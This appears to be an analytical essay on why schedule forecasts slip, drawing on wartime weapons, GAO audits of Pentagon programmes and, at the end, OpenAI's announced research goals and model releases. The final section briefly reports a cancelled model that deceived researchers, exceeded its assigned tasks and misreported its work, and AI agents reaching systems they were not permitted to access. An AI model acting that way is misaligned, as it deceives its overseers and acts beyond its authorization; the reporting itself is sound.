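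Groves had chosen the August date a year earlier, based on when he thought there would be enough uranium, so none of these reasons determined it. He was also planning further plants for February 1946, because many people expected the war against Japan to last until that summer. The project's purpose changed, but the date still depended on the plants. Outsiders who see a programme keep its date while the justification changes may conclude that nobody is willing to reconsider the project. They may be right, but that doesn't make the date less realistic.

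### Weapons that came late

Three other weapons of the same war were also urgent and had strong political support, but missed their dates.

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft with a jet engine and a warhead. The German air ministry approved it in June 1942, and the Luftwaffe aimed to begin bombarding London with it in December 1943. The first attack came on the night of 12 June 1944, six months late. The schedule grew by about 33% counted from approval, and by more if the Luftwaffe set its target date later and the count starts there.

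Some of the causes of the V-1's delay would have held up a peacetime programme too. Production began before the design was ready, and the Germans had to scrap about 2,000 airframes because they were too weak. The war caused other delays. In October 1943 British bombers hit Kassel, where one of the main factories was, and from December Allied aircraft attacked the launch sites in northern France. The Germans had to replace them with simpler sites that were harder to find. Even in June 1944 the launching regiment wasn't fully ready. It fired ten V-1s on the first night, four of which reached England, and then stopped for three days before it could begin a sustained attack.

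The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. It first flew successfully in October 1942, and Hitler approved mass production that December. By the following spring, planners wanted to make about 900 rockets a month by December 1943. German crews first fired the V-2 at Paris and London on 8 September 1944, about nine months after that target date. The factory never made more than about 700 a month.

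In August 1943 the British bombed Peenemünde, where the Germans were developing the V-2 rocket, and the Germans moved production into tunnels in the Harz mountains. Then the rockets kept breaking up in the air. Engineers discovered how serious this was only after they began firing them over land in Poland in November 1943, when the factory was already preparing to mass-produce them. They made tens of thousands of changes to the design. The SS supplied concentration camp prisoners to dig the tunnels and build the rockets. About 20,000 of these prisoners died in the camp and its subcamps, more people than the V-2 killed in its attacks.

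The B-29 was the American bomber that later carried the atomic bombs. In October 1943 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army's air forces, reported that it couldn't begin operating from China until March or April 1944. This date already annoyed Roosevelt, who complained that the United States kept breaking its promises to China. B-29s first attacked Japan from China on 15 June 1944, six weeks to three and a half months late against a forecast made only about half a year ahead.

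The Army ordered the B-29 in large numbers before the first one flew. Its new engines overheated and caught fire, and in February 1943 a fire brought down the second prototype and killed its crew. Factories kept building aircraft while engineers changed the design, so nearly every new bomber needed rebuilding before it could fight. By the end of 1943 the factories had delivered almost 100, but only about 15 were fit to fly. When Arnold visited Kansas in March 1944 to see the first group leave for Asia, none of its bombers was ready. Mechanics spent the next five weeks modifying them, much of the time outdoors in the snow. In China the crews also had to wait for fuel, which transport aircraft brought over the Himalayas.

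### Whether war makes dates reliable

| Programme | Date expected | Actual date | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, June 1942 forecast | Early 1944 | August 1945 | 16 to 19 |
| Atomic bomb, December 1942 forecast | By mid-1945 | August 1945 | 1 |
| V-1 | December 1943 | June 1944 | 6 |
| V-2 | Full production by December 1943 | First fired in September 1944 | At least 9 |
| B-29 in China | March or April 1944 | June 1944 | 1.5 to 3.5 |

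These dates were unreliable even in wartime. The other three weapons were all late, and the bomb was later than every forecast made before August 1944 except Compton's, which gave only an earliest date. Four programmes are too few to give a reliable average, and they aren't a random sample. But they are enough to show that desperate need doesn't ensure a programme finishes on time, since Germany badly needed the V-weapons and didn't have them when the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944. The V-1 attacks began a week later. General Eisenhower, who commanded the landings, wrote afterwards that the invasion might have been impossible if the Germans had had these weapons six months earlier.

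The programmes also had to deliver different things. Groves needed one gun bomb, while the Germans needed hundreds of rockets a month and the Army needed a force of bombers with trained crews. A date for a single unit is easier to meet, because engineers can fix the unit by hand and it has to work only once. Measured by quantity, the bomb project was about two months late with the material for six bombs, which is closer to the B-29's record.

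The bomb's reputation also depends partly on when the war ended, which nobody knew at the start of 1943. If Japan had surrendered in June 1945, the same project on the same schedule would be remembered for spending $2 billion on a weapon that came too late for the war. People who now cite it as an example of meeting a deadline would probably cite something else. Anyone choosing a reference class of urgent programmes should therefore select them by how urgent they were at the start, and include those that finished too late to matter.

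Other countries' bomb projects belong in that class too. Britain was ahead of the United States in theory in 1941 and had at least as much reason to hurry, but it couldn't afford to build the plants while fighting for survival. German and Japanese scientists also worked on nuclear weapons during the war but didn't come close to finishing one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. These projects show that the pressure of war wasn't enough to produce a bomb without money, materials and industry. Their levels of support varied widely, so they can't be used to estimate how long an all-out attempt takes.

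There is better evidence on whether war makes programmes *faster*. The gun bomb was ready 31 months after Roosevelt approved full-scale construction. The B-29 took less than four years from the order for the first prototypes to its first attack on Japan. The later American programmes in Dwyer's record averaged 6.9 years from the start of full development. But the V-2 took about eight years from when German engineers started designing it in 1936.

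The comparison exaggerates what a peacetime programme could gain, because the wartime ones skipped much of what takes up those 6.9 years. Secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. The engineers at Los Alamos designed a gun that would be fired only once, so its barrel didn't need to last, and a few specially trained crews were enough to deliver the bomb. The B-29 crews went into combat with engines that were still catching fire. Priority also helps a programme partly by taking resources from others, and a government can't give every programme the highest priority. Bush's committee wrote that without the highest priority it was "absolutely impossible to predict" when production could begin.

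After the war, the American stockpile of atomic bombs grew much more slowly than Groves had forecast. On 30 July 1945 he expected three or four bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December, a total of at least 18. In the middle of 1946 the United States had about nine. The plants and designs were still there after Japan surrendered, but many of the scientists went home and the Army closed part of the uranium works. Groves may have been too optimistic, and nobody was trying to meet his schedule any more, but the size of the gap suggests that the wartime pace depended on people who were willing to keep it up only while the war lasted.

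## Revising the date of a programme that is late

Groves changed his forecast whenever developments in the physics or at the plants justified it. In a peacetime programme, the official date is a public promise, so it tends to stay the same until a review forces a change. A manager who wants to act sooner can measure how fast the forecast date is slipping, find out why, and re-estimate the remaining work. The choice is then between a later date, less content, more money and cancellation. A manager who sets a new date before finding the cause of the delay will probably have to change it later.

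### Measuring the slip

Suppose a programme forecasts that it has 24 months of work left, and over the next year its completion date slips by six months. Its slip rate is 0.5 (six months of slip in twelve), and it now has 18 months left. At a slip rate of 1, it would still have 24.

If the slip rate stays the same, the time the programme will really need is:

months left ÷ (1 − slip rate)

| Months the date moves back each year | Slip rate | Time needed to finish "24 months" of work |
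|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 months |
| 3 | 0.25 | 32 months |
| 6 | 0.5 | 48 months |
| 9 | 0.75 | 96 months |
| 12 | 1 | Never finishes |

In the invented example, the navy's radar was due in three years as of 2030 and had a slip rate of 0.5. At that rate it would have taken six more years and arrived in 2036. It arrived in 2034 because the slip rate fell. The formula assumes a constant slip rate, so its result is a warning rather than a forecast. Someone who expects an earlier date should be able to name the cause of delay that has gone away.

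The US Navy's Orca, a large underwater drone, has recently had a slip rate of about 1. The Navy now expects its four remaining prototypes in January 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. That is more than a year later than the date in GAO's previous annual assessment, so delivery was no closer after a year of work.

Official dates often stay the same for years and then jump, so a slip rate measured over a few months can be misleading. It's better to measure the rate over at least a year, both for the deployment date and for the tests and reviews that have to come before it.

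### Signs that appear before the date moves

GAO's July 2026 assessment has several examples of programmes whose dates look likely to move.

Officials told GAO that the Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile programme had "effectively zero margin left in the schedule", and it had already cut its planned flight tests from seven to five. To protect the date of the first flight, engineers were testing parts while still completing the design, so they might have to redesign any part that failed. GAO expected that one serious flight failure would probably stop the programme completing all five tests in time. If each flight had an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five would succeed would be 33%.

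Cutting tests can be sensible if the remaining ones provide the same information. But when a programme cuts tests to keep a date, the unchanged date is no longer evidence that the work is on schedule.

Disagreement about how ready the technology is can be another sign. The Army is developing a missile to replace the Stinger, which soldiers fire at low-flying aircraft. The programme office checked its contractors' ratings on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness and found that none of the critical technologies was fully mature and some were less mature than the firms had reported. Officials suggested that the firms might have interpreted the scale less strictly. GAO warns that moving up even one level can take several years, so a small difference in ratings can change the expected date by years.

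The missile's own schedule also has a problem, because the Army plans to start production in the second quarter of fiscal 2028 but expects the technologies to be fully mature only in the fourth quarter. An outsider who knows nothing about missiles can find this kind of conflict by comparing the dates in a programme's documents.

A programme may also withdraw its date without giving a new one, as six in GAO's assessment had done. The Air Force's MH-139A helicopter missed its IOC in September 2025 because too few aircraft were available for retraining pilots. Officials planned to reconsider the date the following April, which made the delay at least 14 months. A programme's slip rate can't be calculated until it has a new date, but it's reasonable to assume the delay is growing by a month each month.

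### Why GAO's average is longer than earlier ones

GAO reports an average of just over 12 years from programme start to delivery. The figure is 6.9 years in Dwyer's record and about eight in Tate's. GAO measures a different group of programmes in a different way, so the gap doesn't show that programmes now take nearly twice as long.

| Programmes in GAO's portfolio | Number | Average time to IOC |
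|---|---|---|
| Already reached IOC | 43 | 132 months (actual) |
| Not yet at IOC | 17 | 149 months (expected) |
| No date, or a classified one | 15 | Not included |

The first two groups together average about 137 months, or 11.4 years. The figure of "just over 12 years", which GAO calls the overall average, is closer to the 149 months for unfinished programmes.

The choice of programmes accounts for part of the difference. GAO looks at the major programmes on the Pentagon's list in a given year, and slow ones stay on the list longer. Suppose the Pentagon starts one six-year programme and one 14-year programme every year. The average programme takes ten years, but at any moment six short ones and 14 long ones are under way, and those 20 average 11.6 years. The effect on GAO's figure is less certain, because its list also includes programmes that have reached IOC and are still in production.

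GAO also measures some programmes from an earlier point than Dwyer does, including those that began on the middle tier pathway and a few that it measures from about Milestone A. GAO's figures include forecasts for unfinished programmes, some of which have already slipped, and GAO expects the average to rise further.

GAO's average is a reasonable check on the schedule of a very expensive system that resembles those now in the portfolio. Dwyer's average is better for a broad comparison with past programmes, provided the planner measures time from the same milestone.

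### Whether testing causes the delay

Once a manager knows that a programme is slipping, the next step is to find the cause. Programme offices sometimes blame testing, since a programme can appear to be on schedule until a test stops it. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) examined this claim in 2011 in *Reasons Behind Program Delays*, which reviewed about 40 late programmes. It concluded that faults found by tests often caused delay and that difficulties in carrying out the tests occasionally did.

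An update, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), lists 39 late Army programmes and the causes of each delay. Most had more than one:

| Cause | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Faults found in tests | 31 |
| Funding, contracts or scheduling | 28 |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 16 |
| Difficulty carrying out the tests | 4 |

The Spider, a landmine system that soldiers control remotely, shows how a test can be blamed for a delay caused by a design fault. Early tests checked the technical requirements but did little to check whether soldiers could use the system. When soldiers tried it under realistic conditions, they couldn't operate or maintain it properly. The Army improved the software and training, and the system passed in November 2012, but the decision to start full production came seven years late. Without the realistic tests, the Army would have had the Spider sooner,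 but in a form its soldiers couldn't use properly.

Some delays come from the testing itself. The engineers developing the Air Force's MALD, a decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar, had to wait for the only Pentagon range with the right electronic equipment. The tests then revealed two faults that DOT&E says would otherwise have gone unnoticed until the first day of combat.

THAAD, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, was delayed first by its interceptor and later by its test targets. Its first six attempts to intercept a target failed, each for a different reason, and the programme stopped flight tests for five years to redesign the missile. Later the interceptor was largely successful, but the Missile Defense Agency couldn't produce target missiles fast enough, and two faulty targets prevented tests in 2008 and 2009. A manager who recorded both delays simply as "testing" would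 not have known whether to fix the interceptor or the targets.

DOT&E oversees tests, so it has an interest in defending them. Its list also includes only late programmes and counts only delay beyond the plan. If a programme planned two years of tests when one would have been enough, the extra year doesn't appear in the table. The evidence supports DOT&E's claim about why programmes miss their dates, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon plans the right amount of testing.

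Delaying the production decision doesn't always delay deployment. The Patriot PAC-3 missile defence system failed to meet some requirements in 2002, and the Army postponed its production decision by at least 17 years. But the Army kept buying missiles and used Patriot in Iraq in 2003, where Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen.

### Estimating the remaining work again

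A new estimate should start from the pace the programme has achieved. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, made nine test flights between October 2024 and about January 2026. GAO reports that the programme had 27 flights left before operational tests were due to begin in September 2027.

| | Flights | Months | Flights per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 9 | 15 | 0.6 |
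| Still needed | 27 | 20 | 1.35 |

To finish by September 2027, the programme would have to fly the missile more than twice as often as before. At the old pace, the remaining flights would take 45 months and end in October 2029. That forecast may be too pessimistic, because test programmes often start slowly and many of the delays came from the old aircraft used in the tests. But accepting the September 2027 date still requires a reason to expect more frequent flights. Officials said they were confident in the design, which doesn't explain why the missile would fly more often.

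Planners for the F-35 fighter made this kind of correction in about 2011. They had assumed that each test aircraft could fly up to 12 times a month, and they reduced this to between eight and ten, depending on the type of test. A given number of flights takes 50% longer at eight a month than at 12. They also allowed for more repeat flights and more time to write software.

A small delay can also grow when the programme misses its place in a queue. The Space Force finished its first new missile-warning satellite in January 2026, four months late. By then the launch schedule was crowded, so the launch moved from late 2025 to October 2026 at the earliest. The new estimate therefore has to include both the unfinished work and the wait for the next available launch, test range or shipyard.

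### Choosing what to change

Moving the date makes sense if the programme understands the cause of the delay and the users can wait. The new date should include margin, because a programme that allows only for the delay it already knows about will probably have to move the date again.

Cutting content works if what remains is still useful. Testing of the Air Force's T-7A training aircraft had fallen behind, so the programme prioritised the tests needed for a usable trainer. It now expects to finish most development tests by April 2028 and the less important ones by May 2029.

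The Navy made a less convincing cut to the reliability requirement for a remote-controlled minehunting system. The system was supposed to run for 150 hours between serious failures, but the vehicle that towed its sonar ran for only an estimated 20 to 45. In 2010 officials replaced the requirement with one of 75 hours for the vehicle alone. A lower requirement is reasonable if somebody has shown that the fleet can manage with it, but otherwise it only makes the programme's failure harder to see.

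*Adding money* helps if money is what is holding up the critical path and there is enough time left to use it.

Deciding whether to cancel requires comparing future costs and benefits. Suppose the navy has spent $1.5 billion developing its radar and needs another $1 billion and three years. If it can buy an equally good radar for $800 million in two years, it should cancel its own, however much it has spent. The navy should also check how its estimate of the remaining cost has changed. If the estimate was also $1 billion two years ago, the true figure is probably higher.

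Cancelling a programme also costs money. After the Navy reduced its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two, officials planned to spend $2 billion on finding other work for the shipyard and on training and keeping its workforce. The Army expected to pay about $65 million to end the contract for its M-10 Booker vehicle.

Waiting too long can cost more. The Army spent seven years developing IVAS, an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, and made almost 10,000 that are now in storage. Soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment. In a June 2026 report on waste, GAO counted three acquisition efforts over eight years, none of which delivered a working capability. The Army is now starting again with another contractor and a new programme name, but any assessment of the new schedule should include the time soldiers have been waiting since 2018.

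### The F-35's successive dates

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 in three versions, for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. The programme repeatedly forecast when it would decide to begin full-rate production, which means building at the full planned pace, and these forecasts help show how its schedule slipped.

| Forecast made | Full-rate production expected | Slip rate since the previous forecast |
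|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 2012 | |
| December 2003 | 2013 | 0.5 |
| March 2007 | 2013 | 0 |
| June 2010 | 2016 | 0.9 |
| March 2012 | 2019 | 1.7 |
| Approved in March 2024 | | 0.4 |

The forecast seemed stable in 2007, but over the next five years it slipped by six years. Someone who saw only the 2003 and 2007 dates would have concluded that the programme had recovered.

Between December 2009 and March 2011, the programme extended its development three times. DOT&E attributes the first extension to late test aircraft, unrealistic assumptions about flight tests, and shortages of contractor staff and laboratories. The second followed a Pentagon review of the programme's costs, which found that the programme needed more time. The third followed a technical review, which found that the design of the vertical-landing version was immature and the software was behind schedule. Each review found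 problems that the previous date had not fully allowed for.

Rebaselining can be necessary, because managers can't use a schedule that everybody knows is impossible, but it also makes the later record look better. In 2013 the three services set new initial operational capability (IOC) dates for the F-35, and all three met them between 2015 and 2019, though the Marines did so with interim software that allowed only some of the planned weapons. The F-35 was therefore on schedule by the 2013 dates but at least five years late by the original plan, which had the first service ready in 2010 and the last in 2012.

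A fair report measures a programme's delay against both its original date and its latest baseline. The first comparison shows how accurately the Pentagon predicted the schedule when it decided to start the programme, and the second shows whether the current managers are meeting the date they committed to. GAO compares restructured programmes with their original estimates, so its assessments still include delays from before a rebaselining.

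### Sentinel and the Nunn–McCurdy law

The F-35's 2010 review took place because its costs had passed a legal limit. The limit comes from the Nunn–McCurdy law, which Congress first passed in 1982. The most serious breach occurs when a programme's unit cost, adjusted for inflation, is at least 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one. Congress added the original baseline to the test in 2006 because programmes had been able to avoid the limit by rebaselining.

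After such a breach, the Secretary of Defense must cancel the programme or certify to Congress that it should continue. The secretary must find that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. The programme must also be more important than those whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and its managers must be able to control costs. If the programme continues, the Pentagon normally restructures it and withdraws the programme's latest milestone approval.

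There is no equivalent limit on delay. Suppose the Navy plans to spend $2 billion developing a radar and $4 billion building 60 of them, or $100 million each. Keeping the development team for another two years costs $300 million, which raises the unit cost by only 5%, to $105 million. At that rate, a delay would have to last ten years to reach the 25% limit. But if the Navy instead buys only 30 radars, the unit cost rises to $133 million and breaches the limit, even though the total bill falls by $2 billion. The Zumwalt destroyer breached the limit this way in 2010, after the Navy had cut the class to three ships.

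DOT&E's Army list shows how poorly the law detects delay. Ten of the 39 late programmes had a Nunn–McCurdy breach, but none of the seven with the longest delays did, and those were all at least six years late. (One of the seven, MEADS, was an international programme to which the law didn't apply.)

Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III in American silos, began full development in September 2020. The Air Force reported a critical cost breach in January 2024. That July, after a review, the Pentagon certified that the programme should continue, but withdrew its approval for full development (Milestone B) and estimated the cost at $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate. The Air Force now plans to restart full development in December 2026 and field the missile in the early 2030s, instead of 2029 as first planned. GAO says it is unclear whether the review's cost and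 schedule estimates are reliable, because engineers are still designing the silos and launch centres.

Sentinel's first flight shows why an outsider should check what a milestone means. In 2025 the programme planned to make the first flight from a silo in March 2028. It now plans to launch a missile from an above-ground pad in 2027, so the "first flight" will come earlier. But in about one year, the planned date of the first silo launch has slipped by at least 25 months, to the third quarter of fiscal 2030. The early launches may still be worthwhile because engineers will learn sooner how the missile performs, but they don't show that the whole system will be ready earlier.

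Measuring from the restart could also hide much of the delay. If Sentinel entered service in December 2033, it would have taken seven years from the new start of development but more than 13 from the original one.

### The five-year limit and the Army's hypersonic weapon

Congress created the middle tier pathway in 2015 to speed up programmes. A rapid prototyping effort has five years to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions and leaves the forces with some usable equipment. A rapid fielding effort has five years to finish fielding a system based on proven technology.

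The five-year limit applies to each effort, so a programme can finish one and start another, and the forces may wait much longer. A programme can also finish on time without delivering anything usable. The limit works best when the technology is ready at the start. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology. It recommended developing such technology separately first, and the Pentagon agreed.

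The Army's Long Range Hypersonic Weapon, also called Dark Eagle, has missed dates both outside the pathway and on it. The Army planned to field the first battery, with four launchers and eight missiles, as a prototype in 2023. Test problems, including a mechanical fault in the launcher, delayed it. In September 2023 the Army moved the date to the end of that year (Judson, 2023, *US Army’s Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon fielding delayed to year’s end*). By January 2026, officials expected to field the battery between January and March at the earliest.

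Over 28 months, the expected date slipped by about 27 months, a slip rate of 0.96. The battery was expected to be about three months away at both the start and end of that period.

The Army announced in November 2026 that the battery was ready. UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready* cites an interview in which General Frank Lozano said that the soldiers had everything they needed, and Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* reports the same claim. Lozano didn't say when or where the Army had completed the fielding. The Army had already described the battery as "fielded" in comments published in July, but Bloomberg reported in October that the fielding was still incomplete. Going by the November announcement, the battery was about three years late, but the exact delay depends on what the Army means by "fielded".

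The second and third batteries belong to a rapid fielding effort, so the five-year limit applies to them. In July GAO expected the second battery between January and March 2027, because the missiles were at least six months late. The Army said it would field the third on time with whichever version of the missile was current, which would let it meet the date even if that missile was less capable than planned.

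The five-year limit can encourage programmes to drop tests or features instead of asking for more time, which is useful if nobody needs what they drop. The Air Force has little time to repeat a failed flight of its hypersonic cruise missile within the limit, and it plans to start buying more missiles before the tests are complete.

### Slowing programmes to fit the budget

Governments also delay programmes on purpose to stay within a budget, as Gray found in Britain.

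Suppose a ministry has four projects. Each costs $100 million a year at full speed and takes four years, but the ministry has only $200 million a year. Of each project's annual cost, $25 million pays for staff and buildings that it needs at any speed, and $75 million pays for progress. At half the budget, a project still spends $25 million on staff and buildings, which leaves $25 million for progress, so it moves at a third of full speed.

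| | Two projects at a time | All four at half budget |
|---|---|---|
| First two finish | Year 4 | Year 12 |
| Last two finish | Year 8 | Year 12 |
| Total cost | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion |

Slowing every project delays all four and raises the cost by half. The example exaggerates the problem if contractors can move their staff to other work, and it leaves out the cost of making two projects wait to start. But the slower plan would be as good only if the ministry's fixed costs were very low.

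In December 2008, a few months after signing the main contracts for Britain's two Queen Elizabeth-class aircraft carriers, the Ministry of Defence slowed their construction to save money in the short term. The National Audit Office calculated the following year that the decision would save about £450 million over four years and add about £1.1 billion to costs after that. The ministry was in effect borrowing money and agreeing to repay about £2.50 for every £1, much more than the government would have paid to borrow directly.

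Slowing production can cost less than slowing development, and it may not affect the IOC date at all. The Air Force recently extended production of its nuclear cruise missile by a year because of a tight budget, and GAO reports that the programme's costs rose by $347 million, about 2% of the total. The Air Force still aims to have the first missiles in service by November 2030. Later missiles will take longer to arrive, but the programme's schedule growth won't include that delay because it is measured only up to IOC.

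Deliberate delay can be a good choice when the threat has receded or the technology isn't ready. If a lack of money is the only reason, the ministry should first compare the cost of slowing everything with the cost of cancelling or postponing one project. It should also record the delay as a budget decision. Otherwise, a later planner may blame the engineers for the lost time and add margin to the next estimate, even though the delay arose because the ministry had started too many projects.

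## Judging the dates that AI developers and militaries announce

Weapons programmes leave records that an outsider can check, such as approved baselines and GAO's audits. AI developers announce their dates in livestreams and blog posts and can change them without anyone's approval. It still helps to ask exactly what the developer promised, who needs it by the announced date, and who decides that it is done, although most of the answers come from the developer.

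### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two research goals. The company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

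Reporters disagreed about whether these dates were goals or predictions. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman calling March 2028 a goal. The Information described both dates as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman's more cautious phrase, "we think it is plausible". A goal, unlike a prediction, can be worth announcing with only a one-in-three chance of being met, so anyone judging OpenAI's forecasting from these dates first has to decide which kind they were.

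Nobody outside OpenAI needed the intern by September 2026, because its intended users were OpenAI's own researchers. Investors were probably a more important audience for the date. Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, reports that OpenAI had just completed a restructuring that gave it new ways to raise capital. A company seeking investment has a reason to announce an impressive date. The date may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to ask whether an estimate supports it.

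On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, the intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company met its date by that definition.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of its researchers' tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for both easy and hard tasks. But over the last six months of data, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

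This doesn't contradict the definition, since human interns need help too. But four to eight hours is at most one working day, and the definition includes tasks of a few days. If half of all six-hour tasks succeed without help, and the need for help arises at a steady rate, a three-day task of 24 working hours is like four six-hour tasks in a row, and only about 6% (0.5⁴) would succeed without help. This is a rough estimate, since the true rate may not be steady, but it suggests that OpenAI's intern needs frequent supervision on the longest tasks in its definition.

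The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers may have mainly assigned tasks they expected the agents to complete, in which case the rates would be lower for research tasks in general.

Much of the other evidence is about how heavily OpenAI uses its agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth running, but they don't measure how much research gets done as a result. Experiments per researcher also rose, though OpenAI notes that its computing power did too.

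The missing evidence matters because the goal originally sounded different. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that Pachocki had described the intern as a system designed to speed up human research significantly. A system might be able to do certain tasks without making research go faster. On speed, OpenAI says many of its staff have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" progress, but warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its usage figures.

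Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade. OpenAI was also the intern's manufacturer and user. Weapons programmes also write their own definitions of initial operational capability, but the definition is normally in a document that officials approved years earlier. The operational authority, rather than the manufacturer, declares that the capability has been reached, and DOT&E and GAO can publish a different view.

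The claim could easily be true, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a figure that weakens it. It is safest to say that OpenAI met its date by its own definition and that no outsider has the data to confirm it.

### What would count as a researcher in March 2028

Descriptions of the later goal vary even more. The Decoder's 2025 report describes a fully autonomous researcher that can run independent projects. In September 2026 OpenAI described one that "can work under human supervision". Part of the difference may come from the journalist's wording. But supervision could mean approving a project every few months or correcting the work every few hours, and systems that need these different levels of supervision could arrive years apart.

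Altman said in 2025 that part of the aim was to "define what that means". If OpenAI writes the definition shortly before the deadline, it will already know what its system can do and can choose a definition that the system meets. Anyone who plans to judge the result should write down a test now, because choosing the numbers early matters more than what exactly they are. The test could require that the system choose and finish ten research projects of at least three months each, with at most one human correction a month, and that researchers outside OpenAI judge at least half of the projects worth publishing.

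The March 2028 goal is also conditional, because OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when the company published its progress, Pachocki also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI will either have failed to build one or have chosen not to.

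### Ratings that restrict the developer

OpenAI also grades its models for danger, and these grades are easier to believe because a high grade brings restrictions. It rated GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model in September 2026, "critical" for cybersecurity. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this means the model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems.

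In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters because of the models' ratings. The rating fits the claim about the research intern, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for it. But OpenAI again did the grading, so the rating doesn't independently confirm the claim.

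A danger rating can also advertise a model, since a customer may conclude that a "critical" model must be very capable. Restrictions on the model are better evidence than the label, because a developer that limits what it sells gives up possible sales.

### Capabilities that were missing or withheld

An AI release may be late because the model can't yet do what the developer wanted, or because it can but the developer won't release it. Someone asking how fast AI is advancing needs to tell the two apart, because in the second case the capability already exists.

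OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it on 3 September 2026, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, so a test of the public version would make the model look weaker than it was.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI planned to launch it in October but cancelled it in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it cancelled the model because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping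 Prior Release*, 2026).

OpenAI withheld a model that could do long tasks but could not do them reliably within limits. A navy wouldn't consider a radar finished if it detected every target but sometimes switched itself on without an order. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore evidence that a more capable model existed by September 2026, but not that OpenAI could have delivered a usable one in October.

The company's explanation is believable partly because it is unflattering. A developer that wanted to disguise an ordinary delay would do better to say that its model was too powerful to release. Holding the model back also put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its rivals. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that by mid-November GPT-6 Astra had fallen behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on some coding tests and behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index.

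OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the model became available in OpenAI's work and coding tools and its service for developers at the same time. If it counts as the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, it reached customers 17 to 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI intended.

Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Either could have been a reason to hurry. But an outsider can't tell from the timing alone whether OpenAI had fixed the faults or had become more willing to accept them. They would need results from the same tests on both models.

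### Delays that nobody sees

A delay of a few weeks is tiny for a weapons programme, but it is a large part of the time between AI model releases. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, followed GPT-6 Astra by 75 days. Outsiders can't calculate schedule growth for either model because OpenAI hasn't published when it started work on them or its first schedule estimates.

Developers also tend to announce a release when it is nearly ready. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra would come soon and released it the same week. Meeting a date announced a few days ahead is little evidence of whether the company can meet one that is two years away.

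Dates that a company keeps internal leave no public record when they slip. The October date for GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have become widely known only because the *Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation. The public record of AI releases therefore probably undercounts delays, just as a list of finished weapons programmes leaves out the cancelled ones. The research goals are more useful for judging OpenAI's forecasts because the company announced them about 11 and 29 months ahead.

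### Pauses that end on a condition

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models after its AI agents had reached systems they weren't supposed to. Each pause was to last until the company judged its safeguards good enough, with no set end date. The pauses were therefore event-driven, like a promise to deploy a radar once it passes its tests.

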